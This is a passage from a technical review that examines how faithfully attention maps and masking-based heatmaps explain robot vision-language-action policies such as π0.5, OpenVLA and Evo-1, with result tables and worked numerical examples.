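The attention figures come from LIBERO-10, so the fairest comparison uses only the masking results from that suite. The last three columns again give the loss in percentage points.

| Policy and region | Mass | Peak hit | Background colour | Black | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, objects | 0.26 | 0.42 | 75.0 | 55.4 | 27.8 |
| π0.5, gripper | 0.18 | 0.17 | 66.6 | 22.4 | 21.8 |
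| π0.5, rest of the arm | 0.19 | 0.05 | 22.4 | 16.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenVLA, objects | 0.25 | 0.36 | 49.3 | 33.7 | 29.3 |
| OpenVLA, gripper | 0.20 | 0.50 | 43.7 | 23.0 | 34.0 |
| OpenVLA, rest of the arm | 0.26 | 0.33 | 44.3 | 42.7 | 38.3 |

For π0.5, the location of the brightest patch is a fair guide to which regions the policy needs. It is most often on an object, then on the gripper, then on the rest of the arm, and hiding these regions harms performance in the same order with every fill. This is evidence in favour of the maps, though three regions would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The sizes of the effects match less well. With background colour as the fill, hiding the gripper harms performance nearly as much as hiding the objects, although the brightest patch is on the objects two and a half times as often as on the gripper.

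OpenVLA's maps are a poorer guide to which regions the policy needs, despite its peak-hit rate of 0.96. Its brightest patch is most often on the gripper, but of the three regions, the gripper is never the most damaging to hide, and with two of the three fills it is the least. Ranking the regions by attention mass is no better overall, since it matches the order of damage for the black fill but not for the other two. So the high peak-hit rate means that OpenVLA's attention peaks on something relevant, but the position of the peak is weak evidence about which relevant region the policy needs most. The knockout results suggest a reason, since much of the image information OpenVLA uses arrives through the prompt and never appears in these maps.

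Each camera's share of attention matches the intervention results better. Shi and colleagues report that about 19% of the attention from π0.5's action queries goes to the wrist camera and 9% to the main one. In Suh and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded 13.1% of the time with a black wrist image and 28.9% with a black main image. The two teams used different versions of π0.5, so this is only rough agreement.

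### Does π0.5 ignore the robot's arm?

*What Does Pi0.5 See?*, a web guide to π0.5's attention maps, describes what it calls the "Arm Paradox". The robot's arm fills much of the camera frame but is dark in the heatmap. The guide's example is a LIBERO task where the robot puts a can of soup in a basket. According to the guide, the policy largely ignores the arm because proprioception already supplies its position, so the policy can attend to the objects and the destination. The guide refers readers to *VLAExplain*, a toolkit by the GitHub user bjrobotnewbie, which records how π0.5's actions attend to images, text and robot state.

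The explanation's first claim, that π0.5 ignores the arm, is partly right. Shi and colleagues found that π0.5's brightest patch is on the arm, excluding the gripper, in only 5% of steps. Hiding the arm but not the gripper lowers performance by between 2.5 and 7 points, averaged over the four suites.

But the gripper is also part of the robot, and painting it out lowers performance by 52.9 points. The gripper and arm together receive 37% of π0.5's attention to the image, so the robot as a whole isn't dark on average either. An overlay can hide this if the attention on the arm is spread over many patches, because each patch then looks dim beside a concentrated peak on the soup can.

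In some tasks, even the arm seems to matter. When the robot must turn on the stove and place the moka pot, hiding the arm but not the gripper reduces success from 64% to 0 with a background-colour or black fill, and to 4% with the mosaic. This task is fragile in general, since a mosaic over the background alone reduces success to 8%. An average loss of a few points would not reveal drops this large.

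The second half of the explanation, that proprioception is the reason, is less well supported. The web guide lists about 14 proprioception tokens in its set-up, but Shi and colleagues' configuration has none. Their π0.5 still rarely has its attention peak on the arm, and it loses little performance when the arm disappears from view. State tokens in the prompt therefore can't be what lets that policy do without a view of the arm.

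A simpler explanation is that the policy only needs to see the gripper. In LIBERO the policy commands movements of the gripper, so seeing the rest of the arm may add little. Suh and colleagues' experiments on π0.5 without proprioception support this. When the palm of the gripper was the only part of the robot left in the main camera's view, the policy still succeeded 75.3% of the time. In the wrist view the fingers mattered most, and removing them cut success to 25.3%.

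This doesn't refute the guide's account of its own policy, which may well use its state tokens. Proprioception can partly replace vision. Suh and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 with and without proprioception and tested them on LIBERO-Spatial. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, the version with proprioception succeeded in 77.3% of episodes and the version without it in 20%. Proprioception also partly made up for missing views of the robot, but it could not restore success when the wrist camera lost sight of the objects. These findings roughly match the guide's description of what proprioception and vision each contribute.

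The OpenVLA results support the same conclusion, but less clearly. The basic model, which has no proprioception, loses 40 to 48 points when the arm is hidden but the gripper is left visible. OpenVLA-OFT, which has proprioception, loses at most 5. The two models also differ in other ways, including how they produce actions, so proprioception may not fully explain the gap.

None of these results shows that proprioception makes the arm dark on a heatmap. The guide draws its conclusion from heatmaps of one kind of policy, and those heatmaps would look the same if the arm were dark for another reason. One test would be to draw heatmaps for Suh and colleagues' paired policies and check whether the arm is brighter in the version without proprioception.

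### Changing the instruction

Shi and colleagues also tested whether changing the instruction could redirect a policy. They replaced an object's name in seven LIBERO-10 instructions and left the scene unchanged. They don't name the policy in their table, but its success rates with the original instructions are close to those of π0.5 in the masking experiments.

| Change to the instruction | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
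|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce → ketchup | 55 | 60 |
| Butter → milk | 100 | 90 |
| Moka pot → frypan | 75 | 30 |
| Black bowl → white bottle | 90 | 30 |
| Two mugs → mugs of other colours | 80 | 70 |
| Book → mug | 90 | 30 |
| White mug → red mug | 75 | 100 |

They conclude that text has limited influence and that the policy often stays biased towards the original task. This implies that they scored the edited runs against the original goal, so a high success rate after an edit means the robot kept doing the original task. Four of the seven edits left the success rate about the same or raised it. The rates are all multiples of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 episodes per instruction, so a change of five or ten points could easily be due to chance.

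The three large drops are harder to interpret. A robot told to put the frypan on the stove might fail at the original task because it correctly followed the new instruction and picked up the frypan, or because the unfamiliar sentence disrupted its movements. The success rate can't distinguish these two cases, but recording which object the gripper closed on would. Other researchers have intervened inside the policy to study how it uses its instruction.

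Shi and colleagues describe the shift of attention from the stove to the moka pot as aligned with the sequence of steps in the instruction. But when the edited instruction named a frypan instead of the moka pot, the robot still completed the original task in 30% of episodes, so it must have handled the pot without being told to. A heatmap that followed the pot in those episodes would have looked just as sensible as the original.

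## Attention compared with random masking on π0.5

Shi and colleagues decided in advance which parts of the image to hide. Another approach is to hide many random parts and work out from the results which ones affect the action. This produces a heatmap without using attention, so researchers can compare an attention map with it. Researchers working on self-driving cars were already using masking to check attention before VLAs existed.

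### An early test on a driving model

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from the video of a single front camera. A small convolutional network turned each frame into a 10-by-20 grid of cells. A recurrent network then gave each cell an attention weight and predicted how sharply the car should turn. This non-transformer model had one set of attention weights per frame and multiplied each cell's features by the cell's weight before using them to steer, so its heatmap was more directly linked to the output than an overlay from one of π0.5's 18 layers.

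To test the heatmap, Kim and Canny sampled 500 points from it, with more points where attention was high, and grouped neighbouring points into "blobs". They then blacked out one blob at a time in the camera image and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. In driving data from the company Comma.ai, 62% of the blobs had no causal effect on the steering, compared with 58% in a smaller dataset from Hyundai.

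Kim and Canny had expected some of this. An attention layer has to select everything that might matter, and the rest of the network then determines what does. Their example is a network that attends to trees and bushes where road signs often stand. Attending to them could be useful even though they have no effect on the steering, because the network has to process that part of the image to establish that there is no sign.

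The percentages are shares of the number of blobs, so the spurious blobs may hold less than 62% of the total attention weight. Hiding one blob at a time can also miss regions that matter. If the car can follow either of two lane markings, hiding one changes little, and the test may discard both. Kim and Canny don't say how large an effect had to be to count. Their network steered about as well without an attention layer. By the standard Wiegreffe and Pinter later applied to text classifiers, this weakens the case for attention as an explanation.

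*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reported a related problem with another driving network, ChauffeurNet. Adding ordinary attention to it produced maps too "vague and verbose" to make the model easier to interpret.

### How random masking scores a region

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, apply random masking to π0.5. Their Interventional Significance Score, or ISS, adapts RISE, an earlier method for explaining image classifiers. For each frame, they:

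1. run the policy on the full image and record the predicted action
2. lay a 7-by-7 grid over the image and decide at random whether to keep or hide each cell
3. replace the hidden cells with a blurred copy of the same image and run the policy again
4. calculate the squared distance between the new action and the original one
5. add this distance to the total of every region that the mask hides
6. repeat this for 100 masks and divide each total by the number of masks expected to hide a given region.

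The score of region i is

ISSᵢ = Σₖ (1 − mᵢₖ) ‖âₖ − a*‖² / (N(1 − p))

where N is the number of masks and p is the probability of keeping a region. The value of mᵢₖ is 1 if mask k keeps region i and 0 if it hides it. The predicted action is âₖ with mask k and a* with the full image. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.3. According to the formula, each mask then blurs about 70% of the image, but they also call p the "mask ratio", which would mean 30%.

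In an invented example, an image has four patches, showing a cup, a gripper, a lamp and a wall. The action is a single distance in millimetres. Hiding the cup shifts it by 3 mm, hiding the gripper shifts it by 1 mm, and hiding both shifts it by 4 mm. Hiding the lamp or the wall has no effect. If p is 0.5, the 16 possible masks are equally likely, and they fall into four groups.

| What the mask does to the cup and gripper | Number of masks | Shift (mm) | Squared shift |
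|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides only the gripper | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hides only the cup | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Hides both | 4 | 4 | 16 |

A patch's score is the average squared shift over the masks that hide it. The cup gets (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5 and the gripper gets (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. Half the masks in each group hide the lamp, so it gets (0 + 1 + 9 + 16)/4 = 6.5, and so does the wall.

The ranking is correct, but the lamp and the wall each score more than half as much as the cup, even though they don't affect the action. This is because masks that hide them often hide the cup or the gripper too. Subtracting the average over all masks, 6.5, would give the more intuitive scores of 6, 2, 0 and 0. Zhang and colleagues skip this step because it doesn't change the ranking. As a result, a moderate glow over the background in one of their heatmaps may represent no effect.

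Chance adds to this. If each mask hides 70% of the image, 100 masks will hide a given region about 70 times, but 65 or 75 would not be unusual. The formula always divides by 70, so a patch of wall that 75 masks hide would score about 15% more than an equally irrelevant patch that 65 masks hide. Zhang and colleagues chose the fixed divisor because it makes the score correct on average. They chose the number of masks and p by looking for the setting that changed the actions least, which doesn't test whether a second set of 100 masks would give the same heatmap.

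Random masking has one clear advantage over attention, which is that it changes the image before the vision encoder processes it, so it doesn't matter that tokens later mix information from different places. If blurring the mug consistently changes the action, the policy was using the mug's pixels, whichever token carried the information. The map is coarse, though, because each cell of the 7-by-7 grid covers about five of π0.5's image patches. Blurring also leaves the colour and rough position of large objects visible, and Shi and colleagues' results show how much the choice of fill can matter.

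### One best action, and 100 extra predictions

Squared distance is a substitute for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more general measure of how far a mask shifts the policy's whole distribution of possible actions. The two are proportional if the actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread σ around one best action. The divergence is then ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/(2σ²), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average actions with and without the mask.

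π0.5 can represent more complicated distributions than this. Suppose the robot could pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. Blurring an unimportant patch might tip the policy from one side to the other, and the patch would get a very high score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score isn't valid when there are several good actions. They argue that the tasks they study have one dominant movement, and they show recorded paths of the gripper in support. Another possible source of error is the random noise from which π0.5 starts each prediction. Unless every run starts from the same noise, some of the measured distance will have nothing to do with the mask, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they kept it fixed.

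The score is also slow to compute. With 100 masks it takes 5.18 seconds per frame, about 66 times as long as an ordinary prediction (0.079 seconds). The policy makes a new prediction every 0.4 seconds in these experiments, so the score can't keep up with a moving robot. Attention weights, by contrast, are available as soon as the policy has run. Hiding the 768 patches from three cameras one by one would be slower still. Zhang and colleagues cover a whole episode by computing the score for some frames and interpolating between them. The interpolated heatmaps blend two measurements, so they could miss something brief, such as the gripper touching an object.

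### The share of influence that falls on the background

To summarise a heatmap in one number, Zhang and colleagues use the simulator to divide each image into three kinds of region. One contains the robot, another contains the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and the last contains everything else, including walls, reflections and distractor objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the share of the highest-scoring regions that belong to this last, irrelevant kind. Their usual version takes the top 10% of the heatmap. On a 16-by-16 grid that is about 26 patches, so if 8 of them are on the wall, the ratio is 8/26, or 0.31. (The formal definition is slightly different. It takes the patches that together hold the top 10% of the total score, which would usually be fewer.)

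Zhang and colleagues say that a robust policy should have a ratio close to zero, which seems too strict. The gripper's shadow on a table can help show how high the gripper is, and a policy may have to look at a distractor to tell it apart from the target. The ratio also depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. A random heatmap would score about 0.6 in a view where walls and clutter fill 60% of the frame, and 0.2 in a close-up where they fill 20%.

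In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the robot has to close a jar. They took the images from a single moment, altered the irrelevant regions in four ways, and calculated the ratio for each camera.

| Change to the irrelevant regions | Wrist camera | Front camera | Overhead camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Added texture | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Warping | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
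| Blurred patches | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The wrist camera has the lowest ratio in every row, and its heatmap highlights the gripper's fingers and the lid. The ratio may be lower partly because a wrist camera sees less background. In the front view, warping the background raises the ratio to 0.56, so more than half of the highest-scoring regions are irrelevant. Yet this is one of the policy's better tasks, with a success rate of 87%.

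One possible reason is that the policy hardly needs the front camera here. The ratio ranks regions within each view, so it can be high even if nothing in that view has much effect on the action. An average over cameras, such as the 0.170 for the example episode on the project page of *Embodied Interpretability*, also hides how much each view affects the action. Reporting the total action change for each camera beside its ratio would show whether a high ratio matters.

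### Does reliance on the background predict failure?

Daniel Hao, who supervised the research, argues in the University of Leicester's *Computer scientists to unveil ‘sense check’ for AI robots at prestigious conference* that a high success rate doesn't prove a policy works for sound reasons, because the policy may rely on visual shortcuts that stop working when the surroundings change. If the ratio detects such shortcuts, it should be higher where the policy fails.

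Zhang and colleagues tested this with 41 tasks in the simulator RLBench. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 tasks, then tested it on those tasks and 23 new ones. Of the new tasks, 13 resemble the training tasks in their objects or movements and 10 do not. They ran 25 trials per task with each of five random seeds, for a total of 5,125 trials. The policy succeeded in 59% of trials on the training tasks, 29% on the similar new tasks and 17% on the dissimilar ones. The dissimilar tasks include taking a USB stick out of a computer, at which the policy succeeded 98% of the time. Without that task, their average would be 8%.

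Across tasks and seeds, the ratio had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate. The policy tended to fail more often on tasks where more of its sensitivity fell on irrelevant regions. The strength of the relationship is less certain than the 205 data points suggest, because they come from 41 tasks measured five times each, often with identical success rates. Treating the tasks as the independent units gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.87 to −0.61. Zhang and colleagues also tried five cutoffs and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation, although they say the other correlations were only slightly weaker.

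The reason for this correlation is less clear. The training tasks have much higher success rates than the new ones, and their ratios may be lower simply because the policy was trained on those scenes. An unfamiliar scene could make the actions sensitive to everything in the image, including the background, while the failures have another cause, such as the policy not having learned the required movement. A correlation within the new tasks alone would help to separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report only the correlation across all 41 tasks. Some failures also seem to have little to do with the background. The policy never succeeded at putting a ring on a peg, placing cups on a holder or sorting shapes, although it was trained on all three tasks, which demand great precision.

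In their conference lay summary of *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues write that robots relying more on irrelevant details were less successful in new environments. But the experiment compares a single fine-tuned policy's results on different tasks, rather than different robots. Someone choosing between two policies would want to know whether the one with the lower ratio in familiar scenes will do better in unfamiliar ones. Finding out would require measuring the ratio for several policies before running the new tasks. Showing that reducing a policy's reliance on the background makes it more successful would require a further experiment.

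### How attention compares with the score

Zhang and colleagues compare ISS with two kinds of heatmap that take less computation, one based on attention and one based on the length, or norm, of each image token's vector. The attention comes from the last layer of SigLIP, the vision encoder, whereas Shi and colleagues measure attention from π0.5's action queries. Each patch's value is the total attention it receives from all the patches in the image, averaged over heads.

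SigLIP encodes the image before π0.5 combines it with the instruction, so for a given image these maps would be identical whether the task was to close the jar or to knock it over. They can highlight objects that stand out, but they contain no information about what the task requires. Both kinds of map are also vulnerable to artefacts in the encoder, such as high-norm background tokens or the fixed bright cells that Larchenko and colleagues found in π0.5. These artefacts may explain why 76% of the regions ranked highest by token norm in the front view of the jar task are irrelevant.

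For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues altered only the irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes, by warping them, blurring random patches or adding texture. They measured how much each alteration changed the predicted action and each kind of heatmap, then correlated the two changes.

| Correlation with the change in action | Warping | Blurred patches | Added texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
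| SigLIP attention | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Token norm | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The column headings are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues list the three alterations in different orders in their text and their chart caption. The table uses the caption's order, which better fits their separate figures for warping on the new tasks (0.79, 0.60 and 0.48). ISS leads attention by 0.14 to 0.16 in every column, so the comparison doesn't depend on the order.

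However, the test favours ISS, because an ISS heatmap consists of changes in the action and the test rewards heatmaps that vary with such changes. In the blurring condition, the alteration is the same operation that produces the ISS score. SigLIP's attention comes from a part of the network that has no access to the action, which may explain some of the gap.

Even with that handicap, the correlations of 0.49 to 0.64 are sizable, and attention is clearly related to what the policy does. But they may have little to do with attention in particular. A stronger alteration probably changes both the encoder's attention and the action more than a weak one does, so a count of altered pixels might also correlate with the change in action. Zhang and colleagues don't include such a baseline.

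The test also doesn't check whether a heatmap highlights the right regions. A map that always highlighted the wrong corner would do well as long as it changed whenever the action did. A more direct test would be to hide the regions that each map ranks highest and compare the effects on the action or, better, on success over whole episodes.

In a separate test of stability, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the irrelevant regions. The cosine similarity between the maps before and after was 0.995 for ISS, 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for token norm. They judge ISS to have the best balance, even though token norm's maps were slightly more stable, because the action changed by an average of 0.002 for ISS and attention but 0.011 for token norm. This is puzzling, because the choice of heatmap can't affect what the policy does. If the test had used the same episodes and the same noise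 for all three methods, the change in the action should have been the same.

A fairer comparison would test ISS against attention from the action queries, preferably layer by layer. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect layers to differ. They painted over the target object in π0.5's camera image with the image's average colour and measured how much this changed the internal vectors from which the policy computes its actions. The change grew from the early to the middle layers and shrank in the late ones. They conclude that the policy gathers information about the object and then partly loses it before it acts. If so, an attention map from a middle layer could correctly show the policy drawing on the mug, even though some of that information never affects the arm's movement. However, their measure divides the change by the length of the original vector, so it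 would also fall if late layers made the vectors longer without losing information.

### The same score in navigation

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) applied ISS to four models that follow written instructions to guide a robot through a building. These models choose moves such as "forward" and "left", so they measured how much each mask changed the robot's position and direction. At 200 decision points, they also marked by hand the parts of the image that mattered for the next move. They compared ISS with integrated gradients (IG), a saliency method that adds up gradients along a path from a corrupted input to the real one. The table gives the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell inside the marked regions.

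| Model | ISS, top 1% | IG, top 1% | ISS, top 30% | IG, top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The peaks of ISS matched the marked regions better than those of attention, except in NaVILA, where the two methods were almost equal. The methods differed little over the top 30% of pixels. Makowski and colleagues conclude that the models are about as sensitive to cues that people consider irrelevant as to relevant ones, perhaps because the models learned spurious correlations in training.

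Makowski and colleagues use the human markings inconsistently. When ISS agrees with the markings more than integrated gradients does, they count this in favour of ISS, but when ISS disagrees with the markings, they attribute the disagreement to the models. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, agreement with human markings shows that a map is plausible, but if a model really did navigate by the wallpaper, a faithful map would highlight the wallpaper and score badly.

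The figures for the top 30% are especially hard to interpret because ISS gives a region a positive score if the masks that hide it also hide something important. This is why the lamp and the wall scored 6.5 in the four-patch example. The top 30% may therefore include many pixels with no effect on the robot's path, so a low share inside the marked regions no longer shows that the model relies on what lies outside them.

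## Raw and gradient-weighted attention tested on Evo-1

Zhang and colleagues tested attention from π0.5's vision encoder. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) instead tested attention from the layers that lead to the action, and followed the robot through whole episodes. Using Evo-1, a VLA with 0.77 billion parameters, it compared raw attention with its own gradient-weighted method, which builds on two earlier attempts to repair attention maps.

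### Attention rollout

An attention weight in a late layer applies to a token that already contains information from other tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which uses the weights of the earlier layers to estimate where that information came from.

In each layer, the residual connection adds a token's old vector to the output of attention. Abnar and Zuidema assume that the two contribute equally. They average the attention weights W over heads and replace them with

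A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the part of each token that stays put. They then multiply the matrices of successive layers. Each entry of the product adds up all the routes by which information could have travelled from one input token to one token at the top.

In an invented two-layer example, an action query attends to two image tokens, one for a cup and one for a patch of wall. The three numbers in each cell are the shares drawn from the cup, the wall and the query itself.

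| Receiving token | Attention weights | Half attention, half residual |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, cup | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 |
| Layer 1, wall | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Layer 1, action query | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| Layer 2, action query | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

In a raw map of the second layer, the wall is three times as bright as the cup. Rollout gives the cup 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.39. The first term comes directly from the cup's token, the second from cup information stored in the wall's token, and the third from cup information added to the query in layer 1. The wall gets 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.25, so the cup is now brighter.

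Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured the effect on the prediction. Attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, and rollout had 0.71. Raw attention in the first layer, where little mixing has happened yet, reached 0.69. In a pretrained model that classifies film reviews, rollout raised the correlation with input gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13.

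Rollout is a rough approximation because it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states change. Abnar and Zuidema warn that a causal mask biases rollout towards early tokens, which would be a problem in a policy like OpenVLA.

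Rollout also ignores the model's output, so for a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, it gives the same map for either animal. This may be why it does worse when a scene has several objects, as a robot's table usually does. In the patch-removal test in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, rollout scored 0.15 and 0.18 on two sets of photographs with several kinds of object, while three methods that use gradients or relevance scores scored 0.40 to 0.46.

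### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring the output in through gradients. The gradient for an attention weight measures how much the output would rise if that weight increased slightly. They multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over heads:

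Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here ∇A holds the gradients, ⊙ multiplies matching entries and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. Suppose a query's attention weights are 0.6 on a wall patch, 0.2 on a cup and 0.2 on a lamp, with gradients of 0.01, 0.5 and −0.3. The products are 0.006, 0.10 and −0.06. The wall, which behaves like an attention sink, nearly vanishes from the map. The lamp vanishes completely because its product is negative, although it affects the output more than the wall does.

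To combine layers, Chefer and colleagues initialize a matrix R to the identity and update it at each self-attention layer by R ← R + ĀR. This tracks how information mixes between tokens much as rollout does, but with weights that depend on the output.

On an ordinary vision transformer, Chefer and colleagues' method improved modestly on rollout. When they removed patches from most to least relevant, the area under the accuracy curve was 24.0 for last-layer attention, 20.1 for rollout and 17.3 for their method (lower is better). The difference was larger for DETR, an object detector whose queries attend to encoded image tokens much as ACT's action queries do. For DETR, they turned each map into an outline of the detected object and scored it against the true outline. Their method had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. Maps score higher on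 this second test when they follow objects, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

### What changes in a flow-matching policy

Evo-1 passes its camera images and instruction through a vision encoder and the first 14 layers of a small language model. According to *Evo-1* (2025), the action decoder consists only of cross-attention layers, so the action queries never attend to one another. In Agrawal and colleagues' set-up, the decoder has eight blocks, and 50 queries attend to 1,025 tokens, of which 1,024 come from the language model and one is for the robot's state.

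The attention matrix in each block therefore has 50 rows and 1,025 columns. These matrices can't be multiplied together, as rollout requires, and there is no identity matrix to add, because no query is also one of the tokens it attends to. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 13 explanation methods, but rollout could be computed for only one of the seven vision transformers because the others lacked the attention matrix it needs.

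As in π0.5, the decoder runs at every denoising step. Evo-1 takes 32 steps here, so each head produces 8 × 32 × 50 = 12,800 sets of cross-attention weights per plan.

Chefer and colleagues have a rule for rectangular attention, which they applied to DETR. It multiplies the cross-attention by the mixing among the queries on one side and the mixing among the attended tokens on the other. Agrawal and colleagues therefore overstate the limits of earlier methods when they write that these assume a square attention matrix, computed once. Their handling of the repeated denoising steps is newer.

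### The steps of GRAF-VLA

GRAF-VLA turns all these weights into one map per camera:

1. It takes the squared length of the decoder's output at each denoising step and adds up the 32 values. This sum is the quantity to explain. Agrawal and colleagues cut the gradient's path between successive steps, so a single backward pass gives the total of 32 separate contributions.
2. It multiplies every attention weight by its gradient and sets negative products to zero, as Chefer and colleagues do.
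3. It combines the heads in each layer, with more weight for heads whose attention falls where the gradient is positive. It also gives each layer a weight, which is higher for layers with large gradients and for deeper layers. Both formulas come from Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, a method for explaining the written answers of vision-language models.
4. It traces relevance through the language model's 14 layers, removes each token's relevance to itself, and averages over all the receiving tokens.
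5. It scores the decoder's cross-attention at each denoising step separately, then averages over steps and action queries.
6. It puts the scores from steps 4 and 5 on the same scale and adds them, with a weight of 0.9 for the language model and 0.1 for the decoder.
7. It arranges the image scores on a 16-by-16 grid for each camera and enlarges the grid to the size of the frame.

The same backward pass also scores the robot's state and the words of the instruction, but Agrawal and colleagues test only the image scores.

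The weights in step 6 are surprising because the cross-attention supplies only a tenth of the final score, even though its rectangular, repeated form is the reason for the new method. The rest comes from the language model's ordinary self-attention, although the gradients there do start from the action decoder. Chefer and colleagues' rule would have multiplied the two parts, so that a patch scored highly if the action queries drew on tokens that drew on that patch, but step 6 loses this link by adding them.

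The preference for deep layers is also strong. With the Meta-World setting of 0.9, each layer's prior weight is about 2.5 times that of the layer before, so the last layer gets 59% of the total and the last three get 93%. Large gradients in an early layer can offset this preference.

The quantity in step 1 measures the length of the output vector, not its direction. A patch could turn the planned movement from left to right without changing that length, and the gradient would then be zero. If attention to a patch makes the output shorter, its product is negative and the method drops it. GRAF-VLA therefore highlights patches that increase the size of the decoder's output, and it can miss patches that change the action in other ways.

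### Raw attention as the baseline

For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues adapted action-guided visual pruning, a technique from *Look Before Acting* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The policy in that paper has a second, high-resolution vision network, and the technique chooses which of that network's image tokens to keep. It averages the attention from action tokens to image tokens over layers 4 to 19 and keeps the regions with the highest values.

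Luo and colleagues chose fairly early layers after studying OpenVLA, π0 and a policy of their own. When they set the tokens for the robot and the target object to zero in an early layer, the predicted actions became much less accurate. Doing the same in the deepest layers made little difference. They conclude that deep layers underuse the image. Another explanation is that the action tokens have already taken in the relevant information by then, so zeroing the robot and object tokens no longer removes it.

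The choice of layer used to guide pruning affected their policy's success rate on four simulated tasks. The rate was 85% with attention from layer 4, 69% with layer 8, 82.5% with layer 12 and 87.5% with layer 16. Averaging attention over layers 4 to 19 gave 88%. The success rate did not rise or fall steadily with depth. Early layers are not always best in other policies, since Shi and colleagues found the strongest link between actions and images in a late layer of π0.5.

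Agrawal and colleagues made two versions of the baseline for Evo-1. The shallow version averages raw attention over layers 2 to 8 of the language model and the first four blocks of the decoder, while the other uses all layers. Both versions weight the language model and the decoder equally.

### Hiding the top patches at every new observation

In a closed-loop test, the robot acts on the altered images, so the effects can accumulate. Each time Evo-1 receives a new observation, the experimenters compute a new map and hide the highest-ranked patches, and the robot then carries out the first 15 actions of the resulting plan (14 in LIBERO). In the opposite test, called insertion, they keep only the highest-ranked patches and hide the rest. If the ranking is faithful, success should be low in the first test and high in the second.

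Agrawal and colleagues hide a patch inside the vision encoder by removing its content just before the encoder adds the position code. The encoder still receives a token for that patch, but it contains nothing from the image. They ran ten episodes for each of the 50 tasks in Meta-World, a simulated benchmark with one camera, and each of the 40 tasks in LIBERO, which has two cameras. All methods started from the same random noise.

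| Patches hidden | Random | Attention, shallow layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 10% | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, 30% | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World, 50% | 33.2 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| LIBERO, 10% | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, 30% | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
| LIBERO, 50% | 52.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The figures are success rates in percent. Agrawal and colleagues don't report a rate with nothing hidden. *Evo-1* reports 80.6% for Meta-World and 94.8% for LIBERO, but those come from separate runs, and the Meta-World figure is averaged over four difficulty levels rather than over tasks.

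| Patches kept | Random | Attention, shallow layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 10% | 7.0 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 22.2 |
| Meta-World, 30% | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Meta-World, 50% | 29.6 | 41.4 | 24.8 | 56.6 |
| Meta-World, 70% | 50.2 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 67.6 |
| LIBERO, 10% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| LIBERO, 30% | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| LIBERO, 50% | 57.2 | 80.2 | 60.8 | 80.2 |
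| LIBERO, 70% | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

The random column indicates how noisy the results are. Hiding a random half of the patches and keeping a random half are the same condition, but the two runs gave 33.2% and 29.6% on Meta-World and 52.5% and 57.2% on LIBERO. Differences of up to about five points may therefore be noise, including GRAF-VLA's lead over shallow attention on both benchmarks when the policy keeps 70% of the patches.

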